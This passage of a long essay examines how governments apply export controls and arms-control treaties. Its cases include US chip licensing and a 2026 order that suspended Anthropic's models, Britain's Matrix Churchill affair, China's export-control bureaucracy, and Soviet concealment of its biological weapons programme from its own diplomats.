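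The State Department has much more power in export licensing than in the Pentagon's compliance reviews, where it has no seat. It can see the application, vote on it, and escalate a dispute as far as the President. The applicant has some protection too, because BIS must explain any intended refusal and give the company 20 days to reply.

American officials may visit the buyer before BIS issues the license or after the chips arrive. In China they depend on the commerce ministry to arrange the visit. An inspector can count the chips in a rack fairly easily but cannot tell from looking at them who has been renting them or what for.

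The Dutch system has fewer formal steps. An exporter applies to a customs office in Groningen, and the foreign ministry makes the sensitive decisions. Departments have no public process for appealing each other's decisions, so the ministry can stop a sale without formally refusing it. In 2019, after American lobbying, it let a license lapse for ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML has never delivered one of those machines to China.

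### Refusals and delays

This is one of the clearest cases of licensing acting as a constraint, since the government kept a willing seller from making the sale for years. But the Dutch officials were probably carrying out an ally's policy more than fulfilling an international obligation.

In fiscal year 2023 BIS denied 2 percent of nearly 38,000 license applications, taking an average of 38 days on each application. Applications involving China fare worse, and in 2022 officials refused or returned more than a quarter of them. Trade can continue even with companies on the Entity List, the American export blacklist. In about five months from November 2020, the government approved 113 licenses, worth about $61 billion, to supply one of them, the Chinese company Huawei. Neither the overall denial rate nor the Huawei approvals measure how strict the reviewers are, because companies presumably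 don't apply for licenses they know would be refused, and the Huawei licenses may have covered harmless goods.

Delay can also stop a sale. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, apparently because of turmoil in the agency's leadership. Exporters lost business even though nobody had decided their sales were dangerous. Such a delay fails the test of constraint because no legal obligation caused it.

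### Matrix Churchill and the Scott Inquiry

Licensing officials can also apply a policy that Parliament does not know about. During the war between Iran and Iraq, the British government told Parliament that it would not approve defense equipment that would significantly help either side to prolong the fighting. After the ceasefire of August 1988, three junior ministers, from the trade, defense and foreign departments, agreed on a looser wording, under which Britain would refuse only equipment that would directly and significantly help an offensive that broke the ceasefire. They did not announce the change, and ministers kept telling members of Parliament that the policy was the same.

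One beneficiary was Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned machine tool company in Coventry. It sold Iraq computer-controlled lathes, which can make car parts or artillery shells. British intelligence had reported that earlier machines were going to munitions factories, but the government approved further licenses.

Customs officers later prosecuted three of the company's executives for misdescribing the machines to get the licenses. Ministers signed certificates to keep government papers out of the trial, but the judge released many of the papers. The prosecution collapsed after Alan Clark, the former trade minister, conceded in court in November 1992 that he had known the machines might have a military use and had been "economical with the actualité."

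Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, investigated for more than three years. In February 1996 he reported that the ministers had changed the policy and that the government's answers had failed to inform Parliament, though he accepted that the foreign office minister, William Waldegrave, had not meant to deceive. The government won the debate on the report by one vote, and no minister resigned.

Three departments examined the applications as the procedure required, but their ministers had already agreed to relax the standard. Without the prosecution, the relaxation would probably have stayed secret for decades. The government licensed exports under a 1939 emergency act that gave it almost unlimited power over them and did not require it to publish its criteria. Parliament replaced the act in 2002, and the government now publishes its licensing criteria and reports its decisions.

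### The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

American officials have changed the chip rules mostly in public, but so often that exporters have struggled to know which apply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, extended chip licensing and introduced the first control on the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Quartz (2026), this left a gap that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may have used to buy advanced chips without licenses. A year later BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that such subsidiaries had needed licenses since November 2023.

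Other decisions were part of trade bargaining. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer the government relented, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Within weeks it suspended this rule until November 9, 2026, in exchange for China's suspension of new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). A government can reasonably trade away a restriction it no longer needs, but an official reviewing an application under such rules is applying the current state of trade negotiations as much as any judgment about weapons.

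The most recent rule concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so a Chinese laboratory could use chips it could not have imported by renting them in a foreign data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the requirement by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centers already supplying that much have 90 days, until mid-February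 2027, to get a license or risk losing future shipments.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. The limit on rented computing should be easier to apply than a test of purpose because it is measurable. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. A chip seller often does not know who a data center's customers are, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary.

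BIS, the licensing agency, did not write this rule, which its press release describes as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). BIS has also not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, BIS's parent department, used its licensing power against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 that week, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

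Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China and does not publish them. They take effect immediately, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A model with a vast number of users went offline because of one department's letter, even though an exporter of 1,000 chips is entitled to a review by four departments.

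Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific reason. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said a trusted partner had shown that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. The government has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

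The legal argument was also new. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to three published opinions in which BIS took the opposite view of remote software, and to a bill in Congress that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power. The November rule on data centers avoids the problem by controlling chip shipments. A customer sued over the June order but dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on this reading.

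On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5. He wrote in his letter that safeguards were now adequate and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order, while it was in force, had also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries.

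Other developers concluded that they should cooperate. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the models of companies that avoid this system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name. The system's details remain secret, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit to obtain them.

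As a constraint, the letter was a striking success because it stopped a major product within hours. No compliance office in arms control has a public record of anything so fast. But the letter worked against a private company that had customers to lose and chose to obey, and no treaty was involved. Under a treaty, the other parties would have wanted to know why the United States stopped this model and left comparable ones on sale. They would have had only a letter that gave no reasons and that they could see only because somebody leaked it.

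## China's arms control and nonproliferation bureaucracy

Until the 1990s, China had hardly any of the offices that the American and British governments use to apply treaties to their decisions. Its government had denounced the main arms control treaties for years, and under the planned economy it could control exports by decree. Between 1992 and 1996, China signed up to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The government now needed officials to negotiate such agreements, file the declarations and tell thousands of new trading companies what they could no longer sell.

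### How the offices grew

The Foreign Ministry set up an arms control department in the autumn of 1997, while it was shrinking in other areas. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) describes the department's divisions for nuclear weapons, for chemical and biological weapons, and for missiles and conventional arms. The armed forces had their own experts, many of whom worked from 1998 in the General Armaments Department, which decided what weapons the military needed and bought them. That department also advised on arms control talks and export licenses, so weapons buyers had a say in arms limits, as in the Pentagon.

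China wrote its export rules one subject at a time, starting with controlled chemicals in 1995 and nuclear goods in 1997. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) brought them under a single statute. The Commerce Ministry was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, and the government asked for public comments on a draft in 2017. In December 2024 the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) replaced four older sets of rules on nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods.

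### Who decides now

The State Council is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. Xi Jinping leads both the Communist Party and the commission.

| Matter | Who handles it | Where major decisions go |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control negotiations | Foreign Ministry | Party leadership |
| Chemical declarations and inspections | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Joint meeting of 17 government bodies |
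| Exports of goods with civilian and military uses | Commerce Ministry | State Council, sometimes with the Central Military Commission |
| Arms exports | Defense industry agency and the armed forces | State Council and Central Military Commission |

The Commerce Ministry has 45 working days to decide on an export license, and may consult other departments or decide alone. If the export would significantly affect national security, the application goes to the State Council, either alone or together with the Central Military Commission, and the time limit no longer applies. The Foreign Ministry helps to assess risky destinations, but the regulation gives it no vote on a license and no right to appeal. The State Department has both in the American system. An exporter may ask for reconsideration of a refusal, but under the law the decision on reconsideration is final.

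The armed forces are partly outside this procedure. The National People's Congress left other rules to govern weapons for overseas operations, military exchanges and military aid, so the ordinary licensing process would probably not apply if the army gave missiles to an ally. The regulation places all this work under the Party's leadership. An official who thought a shipment violated a treaty could tell superiors, but would have no legal means of resisting a decision by the Party's top leaders.

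The chemical weapons office, in the industry ministry, has a lot of routine work. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023) lists 1,450 declared plant sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. By April 2023 the OPCW had carried out 621 inspections in China, 475 of declared Chinese facilities and 146 of weapons that the Japanese army had abandoned there. OPCW staff also visited a small facility at the military's Institute of Chemical Defence in 2019, so the system reaches the armed forces, at least where they have declared a site.

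The dual-use regulation also requires a Chinese company to report any foreign government's request for an inspection related to export controls, and bars the company from agreeing without the Commerce Ministry's consent. In serious cases the fine can reach 3 million yuan, or about $440,000. The ministry that is supposed to catch export-control violations can therefore also block other governments' inspections.

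### The test-ban decision

China was still testing nuclear weapons when governments began negotiating the CTBT in Geneva in January 1994. The armed forces and the weapons laboratories did not oppose a treaty in principle but argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. They had carried out about 40 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and could afford other ways of keeping its warheads reliable. They also worried that American missile defenses might one day stop China's small nuclear force. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and that the treaty would help restrain the United States and Russia.

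The scientists got much of what they wanted. China conducted six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Meanwhile, its negotiators asked for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and disputed the inspection rules, which slowed the talks. In early June 1996, China announced that it would stop after one more test, and it soon dropped its main objections. It signed on September 24, the day the treaty opened for signature (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*).

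Gill and Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials, conclude that the leaders accepted the diplomats' argument and rejected the military's advice to continue testing. If so, this is one of the few cases in any country where a foreign ministry prevailed over a nuclear weapons establishment. The case is ambiguous, though, because the leaders may have decided in principle by 1993 to sign, and by 1996 China may already have had the smaller warheads it wanted, so stopping would have set back its weapons program less than the scientists claimed.

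The diplomats probably had more effect on when testing ended than on whether China signed. The paper suggests that the leaders may first have expected to go on testing until the treaty took effect. The treaty has still not taken effect, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so under that plan China could still be testing today.

Whether the testing ended is now in dispute. In February 2026, days after New START expired, the United States accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, which China denies. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* examines what Washington gained by making the accusation then. If the accusation is true, the weapons laboratories evaded the halt to testing that the diplomats had secured.

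### American pressure or international socialization

Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy did much to shape China's recognition of the dangers of proliferation and its later behavior. His best evidence is China's nuclear trade with Iran. Before American companies could sell reactors to China under a dormant 1985 agreement, President Clinton had to certify that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. In September 1997 China issued nuclear export regulations. On October 16 it joined a committee of nuclear exporters, and at a summit later that month it promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It also cancelled a plant that would have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. Several Chinese officials said China's leaders had cancelled the projects mainly to improve relations with the United States.

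The timing is hard to explain without American pressure. Lieggi, a nonproliferation researcher, found that Premier Wen Jiabao's visit to the United States similarly influenced the timing of a December 2003 Chinese policy paper, more than half of which concerned new export controls.

*Social States* (Johnston 2007) examines how international institutions affect the officials who take part in them. These officials copy other countries' procedures, worry about their country's reputation among the other members, and sometimes change their minds. This is close to Koh's idea of internalization, except that it happens at conferences rather than in courts.

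China's policy papers on defense fit this explanation fairly well. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific, encouraged its members to publish their defense policies. China issued a paper on arms control three months later. Foreign governments liked it more than Chinese officials had expected, and Chinese diplomats began asking for a fuller one. A team led by military officers wrote it in time for the forum's meeting in July 1998. Nobody had threatened sanctions, but the United States had also been asking China to publish its defense policies. Neither paper disclosed much that was new, so China gave up very little by responding to this kind of persuasion.

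The test ban is a harder case for both explanations. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing, and its July announcement cited the appeals of states without nuclear weapons, which suggests concern for its reputation. But Japan had also suspended grant aid over the tests, and resumed it after China signed. Socialization during the talks cannot explain why Zou Yunhua, a Chinese officer who served with the delegation in Geneva, called a test ban "an inevitable development", because Zou published that opinion in January 1994, the month the talks began.

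The two scholars differ mainly in emphasis, since Medeiros also gives a chapter to the growth of China's own community of arms control experts. Bargaining seems to explain more in cases where China had to give up valuable exports, while socialization better explains how it acquired the staff and habits to carry out its promises. The difference matters because a promise made in exchange for American favors may last only as long as the favors do. In late 1997, a Foreign Ministry official implied that China had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran.

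### What the exporters sold

In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia about 35 medium-range ballistic missiles. The two sides negotiated in secret and the Central Military Commission handled the approval, which kept many officials from learning about the deal. Accounts differ on whether the Foreign Ministry opposed the sale or only wanted changes, but senior leaders overruled the ministry either way. Officials at Polytechnologies, an arms company linked to the army's General Staff, told the diplomats that raising money for China's modernization came first and that it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs."

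In 1989 the government created a committee, which included the Foreign Ministry, to review arms deals. When the members expected foreign governments to object to a deal, the Foreign Ministry had to write the justification. Having to defend a sale may let a legal or diplomatic office learn about it earlier, but it does not give that office the power to stop it.

Over the next decade, Chinese companies used the wording of China's promises to continue their missile trade with Iran. In 1987 the Reagan administration suspended its loosening of controls on technology sales to China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. The following March, China promised to stop the sales, but it kept helping Iran build its own version. In 1991 and 1992, in return for the lifting of other American sanctions, China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines on missiles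 with a range of 300 kilometers or more. Chinese companies then helped Iran with a missile that fell below that threshold, with a range of 180 kilometers. They reportedly also sold gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment that would be useful for longer-range missiles. China could defend these sales because it had never accepted the regime's list of parts.

Some of these exports may have happened because the government could not control its companies. Trade reform had created thousands of small exporters, and many probably did not know the rules or treated them as general guidance. A 1998 reorganization abolished two of the bodies that administered export controls and left officials unsure who was responsible. These problems do not explain the Saudi sale, which the country's leaders approved.

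For private traders, a better test is what Chinese officials do once they have a name. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Li Fangwei, a trader from Dalian, over a network that allegedly supplied Iran's missile program, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. American diplomats had been raising his business with Beijing for years, but there is no public record of a Chinese prosecution. In September 2016, Chinese police announced an investigation of Dandong Hongxiang, a company trading with North Korea, weeks after American prosecutors had brought evidence to Beijing. China had the names in both cases, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. Political will seems to explain it, although China could have investigated Li in secret.

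### Two accounts of China's compliance

China says it "strictly complies" with more than 20 arms control treaties it has signed or ratified. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) describes an enforcement system that promptly investigates export violations, but names no cases. It also accuses other countries of double standards, citing the American and British plan to supply Australia with submarines fueled by weapons-grade uranium. The complaint has some force, since Australia would be the first country without nuclear weapons to receive this material for submarines. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the Chinese paper gives only a limited explanation of the country's large nuclear buildup.

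The US State Department's annual compliance reports have repeatedly found that Chinese companies supply foreign missile programs, despite a promise China made in November 2000. The reports have also raised concerns about Chinese military research on toxins. However, the United States is China's rival and finds itself in compliance every year, and much of the evidence is classified.

A smaller problem may be more typical of everyday work. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* cites a report that nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, spilled at a pharmaceutical factory. China should have declared the chemical even if it existed only briefly while something else was being produced. An honest oversight is quite plausible in such a large and scattered industry, and would be little evidence of the government's intentions.

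### Rare earths

Since 2025 China has used its export licensing system against the United States in their trade dispute. The National People's Congress had prepared for this in 2020 by allowing countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls and endangers China's security or interests. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Commerce Ministry began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. That October the ministry added five more metals and extended the controls to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chip technology.

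On November 9, 2026, shortly before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi, Beijing extended its one-year suspension of the October rules by two months, to January 10, 2027. The April licensing rules remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The ministry has treated gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, in a similar way. A 2024 notice banned their export to the United States in principle. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China has suspended this ban until January 27, 2027. The same notice also forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out that this part was never suspended. Officials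 can evidently keep a security restriction in force while using another control as a bargaining chip.

The State Council Information Office's paper, published seven months after the April controls began, opposes using export controls "as a tool for decoupling." China can reply that Washington used them that way first, and the American chip rules of the same period also changed with the trade talks. For a treaty, though, the evidence about China's capacity to enforce controls is more useful. In May 2025 the government began a joint campaign by several agencies against the smuggling of strategic minerals. Refined metals from a limited number of producers are easier to track than a trader's parcels of missile parts, but the weak and confused export offices of 1998 could not have tracked even the metals. If Chinese companies continue to supply foreign missile programs, a lack of inspectors is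 becoming a less plausible explanation.

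## The Soviet biological weapons program hidden from its own diplomats

China's Foreign Ministry at least had a chance to object when China sold missiles to Saudi Arabia. Soviet diplomats defended their country's record under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for nearly two decades, and most of them apparently did not know that it was running the world's largest biological weapons program.

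The Soviet Union settled the treaty's final text with the United States, and the two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. Both signed on April 10, 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, finds that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program a few months earlier. The Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

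### Biopreparat and its cover

Much of the expansion went into Biopreparat, which was officially a state pharmaceutical agency. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for the new program to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic research. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership. Under Leonid Brezhnev the Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the Defense Ministry, so diplomats had no obvious occasion to mention the treaty.

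The 15th Directorate of the General Staff ran the military side of the program, including the Defense Ministry's laboratories. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons development, supervised the entire program. Biopreparat was nominally part of the civilian administration for the microbiological industry, and the agriculture and health ministries also had secret facilities. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, Lev Zaikov was the senior party official responsible for the defense industry.

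Estimates of the program's size vary. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, attributes more than 40 sites to Biopreparat alone. The totals probably depend on how one counts factories that would have made weapons only in wartime. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the staff at as many as 65,000 people, but that figure covers 1928 to 1992 and may not describe the workforce at any one time.

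### Who could know

Leitenberg's lecture slides (University of Maryland, 2013) describe three levels of knowledge at a Biopreparat institute. Under the "open legend", the institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of its work. Staff with more access heard the "closed legend", that the institute was developing defenses against biological weapons. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

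Many of the others must have guessed what their work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand it. But people who guessed the purpose of their own laboratory did not necessarily know about the 40 others, and each institute had two KGB departments to control its records and communications.

Scientists at the military institutes heard about the BWC and were assured that the Americans were cheating. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. The party newspaper Pravda reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print the two articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction.

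American agencies had helped spread the story that the United States was cheating. After President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the program was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council did not find out until 1971, and the operation stopped that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

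Zilinskas writes that the biological program was classified even more highly than the nuclear program, because the BWC was about to make it illegal. So the treaty changed how Soviet officials ran the program, mainly by giving them a reason to hide it better.

Secrecy toward diplomats was not new. During the nuclear arms talks that began in 1969, a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. By the Gorbachev years the Foreign Ministry was stronger. The National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990) records the Politburo approving instructions for talks with US Secretary of State James Baker. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had helped to write his own instructions, which he proposed jointly with Zaikov, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov, KGB chairman Vladimir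 Kryuchkov and two others. But this process settled what to say to foreigners, and there is little sign that anyone used it to check whether Soviet weapons programs complied with treaties already in force.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Workers at a military laboratory there, Compound 19, had failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores had escaped into the air. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). When the story reached Western newspapers in early 1980, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the state news agency Tass accused Washington of trying to speed up the arms race.

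The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the outbreak with Moscow six or seven times. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. Many of the diplomats who delivered this message probably believed it, though it is impossible to say how many. Even Boris Yeltsin, then the Communist Party chief in the region, later complained that the military and the KGB had lied to him. Yeltsin's account is partly self-serving, though. He also said he had later learned of the weapons work and taken it up with the head of the KGB, but kept quiet in public because nobody had asked him.

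The official Soviet story was detailed enough to persuade good scientists. In a 1986 letter, held in the Meselson Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson repeated the Soviet figures of 96 cases and 64 deaths, with all the deaths attributed to intestinal anthrax. Two years later Soviet doctors presented autopsy evidence in the United States, and Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about the disease. His opinion was more useful to the people concealing the program because he had long supported a ban on biological weapons and had no wish to protect a Soviet program.

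A Soviet veterinary journal had published an article on anthrax in sheep and cattle that seemed to support the meat story. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, an investigator of the outbreak recalls looking up the villages named in the article and finding that four lay in a straight line, consistent with spores carried by the wind. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk, mapped the victims and traced the anthrax to Compound 19.

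The Foreign Ministry made one recorded attempt to change the official account of the accident. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarizes Kremlin papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. On January 5, 1990, the ministry sent 15 people a draft proposing to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet position that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister and experienced arms negotiator, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording." Katayev and a colleague commented that Karpov had had no right to disclose such information.

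The attempt lasted six days. Karpov must have known by then that there was something to disclose, and the Defense Ministry stopped him with a single memorandum.

### Pasechnik and the protests of 1990

The ministry had started to prepare for difficult questions because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described the program to British intelligence, which shared the information with the Americans. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, was one of the officials who received it, and he took detailed notes. The two governments wanted to settle the matter privately and did not publish their evidence.

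Biopreparat and the Military Industrial Commission wrote the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to Karpov. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Yet the Foreign Ministry went on denying the program. Karpov clearly bore some of the blame, but he had no independent facts to replace the reply with and, after January, he had good reason to expect to lose another argument.

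Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and Zaikov replied by letter the day after the protest. He conceded that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had developed 12 biological agents and the means to use them. Hoffman thinks the letter was so selective that it misled even Gorbachev. But Gorbachev already knew about the program, since Politburo papers had discussed it, under the name "Special Problems", from November 1986. Leitenberg considers it certain that he knew it was offensive and illegal. According to Hoffman (2011), in *The Dead Hand*, Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, in June 1990 that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction".

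### What Shevardnadze knew

How much Shevardnadze knew about the program is less clear. He had been a full member of the Politburo since 1985, and Zaikov addressed the May 15 letter to both him and Gorbachev. Two days later Baker raised the subject with Shevardnadze during a car ride outside Moscow and handed him a paper. Baker recalled him answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." If Shevardnadze had read Zaikov's letter by then, that answer was at best evasive.

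At the end of July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to prepare Shevardnadze's formal response. The draft, Meselson Archive's *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), already denied any violation. The final talking points, Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*, added that the country's leaders had ordered "rigorous compliance" with the treaty. Both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, which summarizes a talk by Hoffman, says that Shevardnadze "boldly lied." Shevardnadze came close to admitting this in his memoirs. He wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

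On the other hand, Leitenberg names only four men in his slides who knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov. Shevardnadze had to make an effort to get more information before dealing with Baker. The talking points deny only activity "at the present time", and the military had been telling the Politburo for years that it was getting rid of its stocks. Shevardnadze may therefore have believed that the weapons were gone and that he was concealing a past program rather than a continuing one.

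He most likely knew by August 1990 that his statement was misleading but did not know how much of the program was still running. There is much less evidence against him for the years before 1990.

### The visits of 1991

The talking points also offered to let the Americans visit any biological facility named in their memorandum, and even to have American scientists work there, so they could satisfy themselves that the Soviet Union was complying. Long negotiations followed, and the first British and American team arrived in January 1991, the month after Shevardnadze resigned. His successor, Bessmertnykh, had taken the notes on the original protest, so he could not claim that the accusation was new to him.

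At the institutes, Soviet hosts gave false explanations of what the visitors were seeing, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. In March Baker told Gorbachev that the program was colossal, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. By July 1991 Western leaders, ministers and ambassadors had raised the subject as many as 15 times without getting the program closed.

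Hoffman offers several possible reasons for Gorbachev's inaction. One of Gorbachev's closest aides said the military had promised to shut the program down but did not. Gorbachev may also have felt too weak to confront the people in charge, or feared for his reputation abroad. The diplomats' offer of visits was part of a cover-up, but it turned out to be the most useful thing they did, because it brought foreign experts into buildings that most of the Foreign Ministry's own staff could not have entered.

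### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the same month that Pasechnik defected, Shevardnadze publicly admitted a different treaty violation. The ABM Treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a defense of its interior. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, facing northeast across Soviet territory. Soviet diplomats said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and in 1987 Moscow let American congressmen visit the site and then stopped construction. Shevardnadze promised in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. On October 23 he told the Soviet legislature that the radar was an open breach of the treaty and that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth.

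Ten months later Shevardnadze denied the biological weapons program. His formal rank had not changed, so the diplomats' standing cannot easily explain the difference. The radar's visibility explains more of it. Nobody in Moscow could tell Shevardnadze that the radar did not exist, and Washington could raise it in public year after year, but Yazov could assert that there had been no accident at Sverdlovsk.

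The comparison is imperfect. The radar was unfinished and the military could do without it, whereas the biological program was a whole industry and would have been far more shameful to admit. The United States had also made the radar an obstacle to a new nuclear arms treaty. Satellites could see the radar for six years before Moscow admitted the violation, so getting it dismantled also required a leader who wanted better relations.

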